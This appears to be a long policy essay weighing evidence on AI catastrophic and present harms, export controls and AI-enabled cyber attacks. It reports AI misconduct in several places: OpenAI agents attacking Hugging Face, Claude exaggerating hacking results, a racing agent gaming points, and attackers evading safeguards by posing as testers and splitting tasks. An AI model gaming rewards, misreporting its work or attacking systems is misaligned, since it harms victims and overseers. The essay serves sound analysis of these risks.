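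Hendrycks and colleagues rely more on threats. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which sold data services to AI developers and the US military. The three dangers they name are rival states racing for dominance, terrorists with AI-designed weapons, and systems that escape human control. To counter the terrorists, they want governments to track AI chips as they track fissile material, companies to protect model weights from theft, and AI systems to have safeguards that block dangerous requests.

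Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence between rival states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project, because they lose if it succeeds and also if the country loses control of what it built. The sabotage could be a quiet cyber attack that spoils a training run or, at the extreme, a strike on a data centre. Each state knows this and holds back from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, and they suggest ways to keep it stable, such as building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how a conflict would escalate.

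*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an ambitious arrangement to deal with an uncertain danger. States would have to detect a secret project and judge correctly that it was a bid for dominance. A mistaken strike could start the war the arrangement is supposed to prevent, which is close to Leicht's fear about securitisation. A reader can accept all of the paper's warnings and still prefer Metreweli's hotlines to this arrangement.

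Metreweli's warnings varied in strength. She said that AI "might" speed up access to chemical or biological weapons, and that MI6 was "tracking" such risks, which she called "potentially catastrophic". She was describing how bad the harm would be, and said little about how likely it is. She hedged less when she spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement", which is the more speculative claim, and she gave no date for it. If she is right about self-improvement, the first step in the chain becomes far more urgent, because defenders can't plan for capabilities that change faster than their plans. The other steps don't depend on that claim.

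### Waiting for proof

The fourth step has the least direct evidence. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* article, supports it with recent history. The attacks of September 2001 upended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. The Arab revolutions pulled Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hopes of a stable relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd say policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms those forces might take.

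Their opening argument is milder than their title. They say that nobody can know for certain how AI will develop, and they ask leaders to prepare whether they are "bullish or bearish" about it. Leaders can follow this advice and plan for the worst case without assuming that it will happen.

The three examples are also a biased sample, because Chorev and Predd chose crises that happened, whose warning signs are easy to find in hindsight. A fair test would also count the trends that looked just as ominous but never became crises. Still, the cases show that evidence of a trend often isn't enough to get a government to plan, so officials who promise to act once they have evidence may not do so.

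The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by people who had built the first atomic bombs, warns in *Converging Risks* (2026) that "waiting for definitive evidence before acting may itself carry risks". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for that work. The Federation wants officials to ask of any proposal what evidence would count for or against the danger, whether that evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course, and whether anyone can produce it sooner.

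The answers to those questions depend on the danger. Small cyber attacks happen every day, so investigators regularly get new evidence to study. An engineered pandemic might come without such warning. Loss of control seemed to be the same until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and people stopped them. That incident provided evidence without a catastrophe, so the fourth step is false if it means that only a disaster can provide proof.

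A weaker version of the argument still holds, in which the warning comes but leaves too little time. An incident in July helps far more with a defence that takes six months to prepare than with one that takes five years. The warning also has to persuade people. The Hugging Face attack barely changed Kaplan's view, while OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. If reasonable people can disagree this much about the same near miss, a government that wants agreement before it acts may have to wait a long time.

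### The June restriction

Ten days before the Five Eyes warning, the US government became the first government to force a company to withdraw a frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control order on 12 June covering Fable 5 and its more capable relative, Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including US residents and Anthropic employees. To comply, the company switched the models off for everyone.

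In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this an escalation in the use of export controls. Two weeks later the government let a small group of American partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a very limited group and agreed to let officials vet its customers one by one, according to The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models.

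That same day Ratcliffe gave his speech about CIA purchasing. He said that he and the president's other advisers had been discussing frontier models, and that it "would not be misplaced" to call their capabilities "akin to digital nuclear weapons". An AFP report in the Straits Times interpreted this as a tacit defence of the restriction. But the Commerce Department was lifting the restriction after 18 days and restoring access for hundreds of millions of customers, which no government would do with a nuclear weapon.

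The comparison fails in other ways too. A model that finds software flaws can also help a hospital repair them, while a bomb has no comparable use. Building a bomb takes scarce uranium, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer the point about scarcity by comparing AI chips to uranium, since running a powerful model at scale takes a great many chips. Ratcliffe drew a different lesson from his own comparison. He admitted that he couldn't predict how fast AI would advance, and argued that the CIA "can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" to adopting it. In December he responded to Metreweli's speech by saying "It's like any technology", according to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*.

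The restriction is good evidence that some officials took the near-term threat seriously, because they disrupted one of America's leading AI companies in a single evening. The evidence would be stronger if the officials themselves had suffered most of the harm, rather than Anthropic and its customers.

The order does not prove that the models were dangerous, and it gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed that the concern arose from a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had reason to play the problem down, and the government may have known more than it told the company. Outsiders can't tell whether the models were dangerous, or whether the order was an example of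 threat inflation, without seeing the evidence.

It also doesn't prove that safety was the only motive. The Pentagon had listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk earlier in the year. *Giám đốc CIA ví AI với vũ khí hạt nhân*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, mentions that dispute alongside the June order. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks of talks had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but that term is very vague. However, OpenAI had no such dispute and accepted similar treatment in the limits on GPT-5.6, which is evidence against the idea that officials were simply punishing Anthropic.

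The decision to lift the controls is just as hard to interpret. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says that Anthropic had added more safeguards. Lutnick's notice, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, refers to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the chance that they reach people who shouldn't have them. The safeguards may have fixed a real problem, or officials may have overreacted and needed a face-saving way to reverse the decision, and the 18 days are consistent with either explanation.

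The order's ban on foreigners also shows that officials had spies and foreign criminals in mind. Such a ban would do nothing about an AI system that escapes its operators, who could all be American citizens, so the June restriction is not good evidence that Washington feared loss of control.

It is more useful as a test of the third step. Anthropic could withdraw its models within hours because they ran on servers it controlled. Isaac Harris runs the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI and national security. Tiền Phong quotes him as saying it is unclear how Washington would treat equally capable Chinese models with fewer safeguards. If such a model were open-weight, ordering its developer to withdraw it would not remove the copies others had already downloaded.

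### Why prepare for this danger and not every other

A sceptic can object that the four steps would require a government to spend money on every imaginable disaster that is unproven and would take years to prepare for. Kaplan ranks extinction by AI with an attack by hostile aliens, and a planet-wide shield against aliens would also take a long time to build.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading physicist, dismissed harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard read the remark and sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. They also cite the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who insisted on "thinking about the unthinkable".

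The story shows that a great expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible. It doesn't show that today's sceptics are wrong, since experts have also rightly dismissed plenty of ideas. Szilard had the advantage of a mechanism, in which one neutron splits an atom, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. Other physicists could look for a material that behaved this way, and after the discovery of fission in 1938 they found one. This suggests that it is reasonable to judge AI warnings by whether they describe a mechanism researchers can test. Researchers can test whether a model would help criminals break into substations, but they can't test a claim as vague as "AI will find some way to kill us".

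The questions from the Federation of American Scientists provide a similar test. The alien invasion fails because there is no trend to measure and no early evidence to look for. AI-assisted hacking passes easily, and loss of control passes in part. Researchers can check whether models evade monitoring or resist correction, but they have much less evidence about whether a future system could do so against a whole society's efforts to stop it.

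Another reply is to choose preparations that are worth having even if the danger never comes. The Federation favours policies that hold up across a range of possible futures, and Chorev and Predd's appeal to bulls and bears alike follows the same logic. The best example is the Five Eyes agencies' list, which tells leaders to patch faster, replace unsupported systems, limit who can log in, disconnect what doesn't need to be online and rehearse for a break-in. The agencies themselves call these actions "not new", and CNA, carrying a Reuters report, noted that the statement mostly restated core advice. That is why following it carries so little risk. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, a hospital that had replaced its unsupported computers would still be safer from ordinary criminals.

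The Federation's test is narrower than it sounds. The Federation describes three views of AI: that it is mostly hype, that it is a powerful but manageable technology, and that it could become an autonomous power. But it then examines global risk largely through the last two. Expensive preparation is most likely to be a waste if AI disappoints, so a policy hasn't really passed the test until someone has checked it against that future as well.

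This reply also doesn't justify everything that people who make the argument want. Chorev and Predd write that some measures which look unnecessary today will seem self-evident in hindsight. Some will, but others will look foolish, and an official has to choose without hindsight. She can ask which measures she would regret if the danger turned out to be small. She would hardly regret a hotline to Beijing. An order that cuts off a company's customers without explanation would be harder to defend, and sabotage of a rival's data centre could itself be a disaster. For measures like the last two, she needs evidence about the particular danger, because the need to start early doesn't show that their benefits outweigh their harms.

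## The case for putting present harms first

A third group of critics agrees that governments have been slow to deal with AI, but thinks they are worrying about the wrong harms. Hiring software can screen out applicants by race, and people use AI to make fake pornography and spread false news. These critics say that talk of future catastrophe draws attention, money and lawmaking away from such problems. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the call in a *Nature* editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

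A person can hold this view and still think that AI does more damage than officials admit. The dispute is about which harms to address first, and people with very different interests take the same side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who sees the warnings as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. It also cites Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems deserve our full attention. Strict rules for future models would have applied to Meta, so the company also stood to gain from the argument.

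The critics focus on different present harms. A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term risks the committee listed were cyber attacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are mostly matters for police and intelligence agencies. Gebru and many academic critics are more concerned with discrimination and surveillance, harms the state itself may be causing.

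The complaint also comes in two versions. In the individual version, people who hear about extinction worry less about biased software. In the institutional version, ministries, funders and legislatures shift their effort away from present harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, a ministry might move its budget elsewhere even if voters cared about biased software as much as ever.

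### What people think after reading about extinction

The best evidence on the individual version comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not choose them after seeing the results. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

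Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

In Study 1, participants then rated only how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

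The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P value indicates how surprising a difference that large would be if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
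| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines distracted people, the figures for immediate harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one of those six is statistically convincing. The exception is a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, the largest effect in the table on a ten-point scale. It just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Study 3 did not reproduce it. Based on the published P value, the true effect in Study 3 probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a drop as large as Study 2's looks unlikely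 among Americans. However, half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 included no Britons.

Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, even after reading about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's title states without qualification that the narratives do not distract, but they report in their results that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which fits the mixed figures better.

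The study design limits what an official can conclude from the results. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, while the critics object to years of coverage. A rating scale also lets people give every danger a high score, whereas a minister with one slot in the legislative timetable has to choose. The studies did include rankings and a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses only the three ratings. The participants were also members of the public, so the experiments provide very little evidence about whether institutions get distracted.

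### What institutions did

In May 2023 many prominent figures in AI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this way of talking then spread into government and dominated both Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the discussions of AI rules among the G7 group of rich democracies. The paper calls the result a "visibility gap" between real-world consequences and speculative risks.

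To help close the gap, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted them into 14 categories. The harms ranged from those to one person, such as a discriminatory output, to those affecting society or the natural world. Bias and discrimination came up especially often. The review is good evidence that researchers had plenty to tell governments about present harms, but weaker evidence that governments ignored them, because it did not code the summit's documents or budgets in the same way. It also covered only English-language work from October 2023 or earlier, much of it not yet peer reviewed.

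Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, after conferences in 2023 and 2024 that had focused on safety. Brookings called this "all to the good" while resources are limited, and wanted policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks. It argued partly that AI companies were "not very close" to building a system that could threaten us. That judgement looks much weaker after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a year later, but the argument about limited resources doesn't depend on it.

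Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release of 14 February, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, delivered the same day, Kyle said "we reject the doomsayers and the pessimists".

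The government's own statements make it less clear that the institute abandoned work on a present harm. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, little work on bias was lost, because the institute had not been doing much. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) added in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on discrimination by AI. That defence relied on one department being responsible for both the institute and those programmes, but the AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office.

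The institute did not drop the speculative risks either. In the same letter, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", without anyone misusing them, and that the government could not afford to ignore this. Although he had just rejected the doomsayers, he kept loss of control on the institute's list and left bias off it.

The events of 2025 cast some doubt on the institutional version. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention once such talk fell out of favour. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which compares AI governance across countries, found that they still lagged. Safety and security was one of the fastest-growing areas, but governments mostly worked on technical safeguards such as reliability and protection against misuse, and did much less about surveillance, intimidation and discrimination.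 This supports the critics' complaint that people suffering these harms get too little help, but not necessarily their explanation. Attention may have gone to national security or economic growth instead, and growth took up much of Kyle's speech.

### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made this argument in interviews and opinion pieces, so its steps are often unstated. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it as follows:

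1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - a. Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
   - b. Technology executives dominate the policy debate and argue for regulating themselves.
   - c. AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
   - d. Political leaders aim their legislation at future AI.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

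From these premises it follows that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings caused this, and think it more likely that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worries. Executives are also prominent in the AI policy debate, but their wealth and power explain this well enough without the extinction warnings. Executives have been prominent in debates about tobacco and energy too, where they usually played the risks down.

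The claim that companies use their public messages to keep attention on the distant future had little support when Swoboda and colleagues examined it. In February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which a company with that aim would be unlikely to do. The claim is somewhat stronger now that Anthropic has mentioned an existential threat in its share prospectus.

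Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians can act on present harms while others are warning of extinction, but not how much more politicians would have done without the warnings.

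The same problem affects the evidence against the second premise. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis that found public interest in AI ethics and funding for it had held steady or grown. But ChatGPT raised interest in AI generally that year, and both might have grown faster with less competition. They are right that attention isn't a fixed quantity, since a frightening story about AI can lead people to ask what else it might do. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, an engineer who spends a month removing racist material from training data may do nothing to reduce existential risk.

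Uuk works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, so a reader might want to check the paper's choice of examples. The paper's version of the critics' argument is also harder to defend than it needs to be, because it fails if any of the four effects is missing. A critic could drop three of them and argue only that politicians are writing laws for the wrong AI systems.

More lists of present harms may not settle this dispute. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare arguments about AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that opposing sides rarely disagree about current facts. On existential risk, they mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what. The distraction argument is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could in principle settle it.

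### Measures that serve both ends

Many people reject the choice between present and future harms. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks why we shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI does to society now could make other catastrophes more likely. For instance, false stories spread by AI might make it harder for two nuclear powers to calm a crisis. The paper suggests mechanisms like this but does not estimate how likely they are.

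An impact assessment, in which an organisation must look for possible harms before it uses an AI system, helps with both present harms and future risks. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists such assessments among the things that people worried about social harms and people worried about runaway AI agree on. Suppose a hospital wants software to decide which patients a doctor sees first. An assessor can check whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups, and whether nurses can overrule it and switch it off. Both checks protect patients now, and the second also gives the hospital practice in keeping control of a machine.

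Research into misalignment in today's models is another example. Brookings describes an AI agent that was supposed to win a computer race but had been trained to collect points, so it went round in circles collecting them and never tried to finish. A company that learns to prevent such failures gets a better product this year, and Brookings thinks the work might also provide clues to controlling much more capable systems. However, a method that works on a simple agent could fail on one that can plan around it.

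Some critics go further and say the overlap makes separate work on catastrophe largely unnecessary. They argue that if AI can destroy us only through human carelessness, greed or malice, reducing those failings, which we should do anyway, also deals with the larger danger. Swoboda and colleagues answer that someone has to study the catastrophic scenarios to learn which failings matter most. A hospital's assessor, for example, would not discover by chance how a model might copy itself to another company's servers.

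### Danzig's case for absorbing today's systems

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, wants governments to put the present first. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview, he said that the Pentagon has already woken up to AI and now has to "get out of bed". AI automates both the repair of software and attacks on it, he argued, so the first to adopt it gains a large but short-lived military advantage. An agency that patches its systems before an enemy can probe them is far safer than one that patches them a year later.

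He thinks officials use the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an excuse for delay, telling themselves it will change everything. He expects AI to improve unevenly, quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, with no single moment that makes everything else irrelevant. In the 1990s, when he wanted to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg told them such a vaccine was a fantasy.

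Danzig criticises officials who wait for AGI, but he still wants the government to prepare for it. He says the best way is to build expertise and form relationships with the AI companies now, because an organisation that has learned to use today's systems will be better placed to handle the next ones. He also thinks the government must work out how to control a superintelligence in private hands before a crisis forces it to.

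Danzig's interviewer, Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, had seen a different problem. Officials often told him that AI might speed up some process by 30% within 18 months, but they missed how much else could change. An agency that thinks this way could follow Danzig's advice, absorb every new tool and still be unprepared for a system that acts on its own. Collins also pointed out that a department has limited staff time, which is the distraction argument applied to institutions. Danzig agreed that narrow thinking was a problem but still wanted more emphasis on the present.

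### Data that would settle the institutional version

Bristow and colleagues report that people who work on social harms complain of an imbalance in resources, and that some on the other side deny there is one. To settle that question, governments and large donors would need to publish what they spent on each kind of harm each year, starting before 2023.

Spending totals alone would not prove that frontier AI distracts from present harms. Suppose a ministry spent £10 million on tackling biased software and £10 million on frontier AI in 2022, and four years later spends £10 million and £50 million. One side will say that funding for work on bias has not fallen, and the other that its share has dropped from half to a sixth. Whether frontier AI took money from that work depends on where the extra £40 million would otherwise have gone. Records of rejected funding bids would help answer this,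 especially if they showed that a discrimination programme lost out to a frontier AI team.

Staff records would help in a similar way. The AI Security Institute's growth did little harm to the equality and privacy regulators if it recruited mainly from AI companies, but it may have weakened them, even though their budgets stayed the same, if it hired their few technical specialists.

Researchers could count bills, hearings and enforcement cases by type of harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) already sorts federal AI governance this way, with separate categories for inequality and for capabilities that could cause mass harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026) similarly examines whether research on harm to Black people grows, stalls or ends up in separate venues as the field of AI safety grows.

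Such counts need to cover several years, because warnings of extinction became prominent in 2023 and lost favour at the Paris summit in 2025. If the warnings drew effort away from present harms, the share of effort going to those harms should have fallen after 2023 and recovered after 2025. A fall with no recovery would point to another cause, such as the turn towards security and growth.

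## What the evidence on cyber attacks shows

Cyber attacks are the best-documented near-term threat from AI, because researchers can stage them safely and victims often keep records of real ones. By the end of 2026 there was strong evidence that AI models can carry out long attacks in a laboratory and good evidence that criminals and spies use these models, but very little evidence of how much AI had increased the harm to victims.

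### How far models get in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how long a hacking task AI models can complete on their own. As in METR's graph, a task's length is the time a person would need to do it. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI at first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then are improving faster still.

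Those two rates soon lead to very different forecasts. If a model can handle one-hour tasks today, its successors will handle eight-hour tasks in two years at a doubling time of eight months, or tasks of about 28 hours at a doubling time of five months. But an estimate that has changed this much could change again, in either direction.

A real attack also requires a model to combine many tasks. To test this, AISI uses a simulated company network in which the attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. In the spring of 2026, AISI gave several models ten attempts each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never finished and averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, finished three times and averaged 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished twice, and a later version of Mythos Preview finished six times.

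Ten attempts are too few to rank a model that succeeds three times above one that succeeds twice. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The change from no successes to six is more informative, but a modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden new ability. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step and can't retry, it will finish all 32 steps about 3% of the time. With a 96% chance per step, it will finish about 27% of the time.

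The simulated network also has no defenders watching for the attacker and trying to throw it out, as a well-run company would, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell from this test whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. Suppose a model finishes the simulation 30% of the time, and defenders are added who have a 5% chance of catching it at each of the 32 steps. It would get through every step unnoticed only about 19% of the time, so its overall success rate would fall to about 6%.

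Many real networks have no such defenders. A small council with nobody on duty at night may resemble AISI's simulation more than a bank does. The test is most informative about the organisations that are worst at protecting themselves, which are also the easiest for criminals to rob.

### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force. The remark was widely repeated because spy agencies ought to have some of the best-defended networks in the world.

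Twelve days later, an unnamed official gave the Associated Press a milder account, published in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official said this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

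Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, adds that this was a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, and that nobody claims an outsider got in. By then, the story on social media had become "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner in *The Economist*, wrote that reading the quote literally would be a mistake. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and he regretted leaving out the caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI*.

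Neither version is well supported. Warner was repeating what someone else had told him, and he was arguing for compulsory testing of new models, so a dramatic example helped his case. The official was anonymous and spoke for a government that has reason not to admit to weaknesses in its most secret networks. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Outsiders don't know where in the networks Mythos started, what tools it had or whether anyone was trying to stop it. If the testers started it inside a network that has no connection to the internet, it didn't have to get into that network, which is the hardest part of a real attack.

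That month, more than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift its restriction on Anthropic's models. They didn't address Warner's claim directly, but wrote that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them use such models in their work, so they had an interest in getting access back. If they are right, the threat is still worrying, because attackers can find similar abilities elsewhere and withdrawing one company's models does little to slow them down.

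### From one spy campaign to a general rise

In November 2025 Anthropic published the first detailed account of spies handing most of an attack to AI. It said a group it called GTG-1002 had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers pretended to be security testers and broke the work into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

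Several security researchers were unconvinced by Anthropic's report, in which the company was describing the power of its own product. The researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for not publishing the technical traces that would let other companies check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

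Even if the 80–90% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure uplift. Much of any break-in is repetitive searching, which hackers automated long before language models existed. With those older tools, the attackers might have reached the same targets more slowly, or had time for only five of the 30.

A year later, the evidence that attackers use AI in this way is much stronger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations prevent and respond to cyber attacks, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Many involve "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan an attack, read the results and try something else. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that some of these attacks took services down or gave the attackers access they could use later.

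The American agency CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" of this kind by November, in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA's evidence is stronger than Anthropic's in one way, because the agency sells no AI model and dealt with the victims directly. But "numerous" is too vague to show how many incidents there were.

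The frameworks began as legitimate tools for companies to test their own security, and they are cheap to run. The firm Infrawatch found 8,105 computers running them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those computers presumably belong to honest testers, so the figure shows how widely the tools have spread but is weak evidence of how many attacks have occurred.

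Attackers often combine the frameworks with open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. That makes them harder to stop than GTG-1002, which was using Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could spot and close its accounts. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been adapting and retraining openly available models.

### Old weaknesses, many more attempts

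The NCSC's findings also partly support the sceptics. The attackers were using old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, though the attacks were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them", the agency wrote in its annual review, which techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* summarises. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, weak passwords or tricking people. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a genuine account.

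The NCSC had partly predicted this. In a 2025 forecast, it wrote that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The volume of attacks did rise, but many of those in late 2026 used even simpler methods. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC found the frameworks exploiting weaknesses that no software company can patch, such as leaked passwords, default passwords and badly configured systems. CISA's order in June to patch serious flaws within three days would not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password.

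A threat can grow a lot even if attackers use only old techniques. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of attempted break-ins succeed. A gang that makes 1,000 attempts a year gets into 10 organisations. If AI lets it make 10,000 attempts for the same money, it gets into 100. AI "simply magnifies" this gang, in Klippenstein's phrase, but harm could rise tenfold with the same techniques and the same success rate.

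The example assumes that the extra attempts go to new targets and that the success rate stays at 1%. If 10 of 1,000 organisations have a weakness the gang can exploit, and the gang attacks all 1,000 ten times, it will still break into only those 10. Criminals also have to turn a break-in into money, and a gang that can negotiate only 20 ransoms a year gains little from its other 80 victims. Defenders can lower the success rate too. If they halve it to 0.5%, 10,000 attempts produce 50 break-ins, which is five times the original number rather than ten times.

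Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, gives a reason to expect that many of the extra attempts will reach new targets. Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they spent their time on valuable victims, and everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough that attackers can use them to study a small company's forgotten web pages and home-made software with the same care. If he is right, organisations that were safe because skilled attackers ignored them are losing that protection. The average loss per break-in might fall as attackers move to smaller victims, even while total losses rise.

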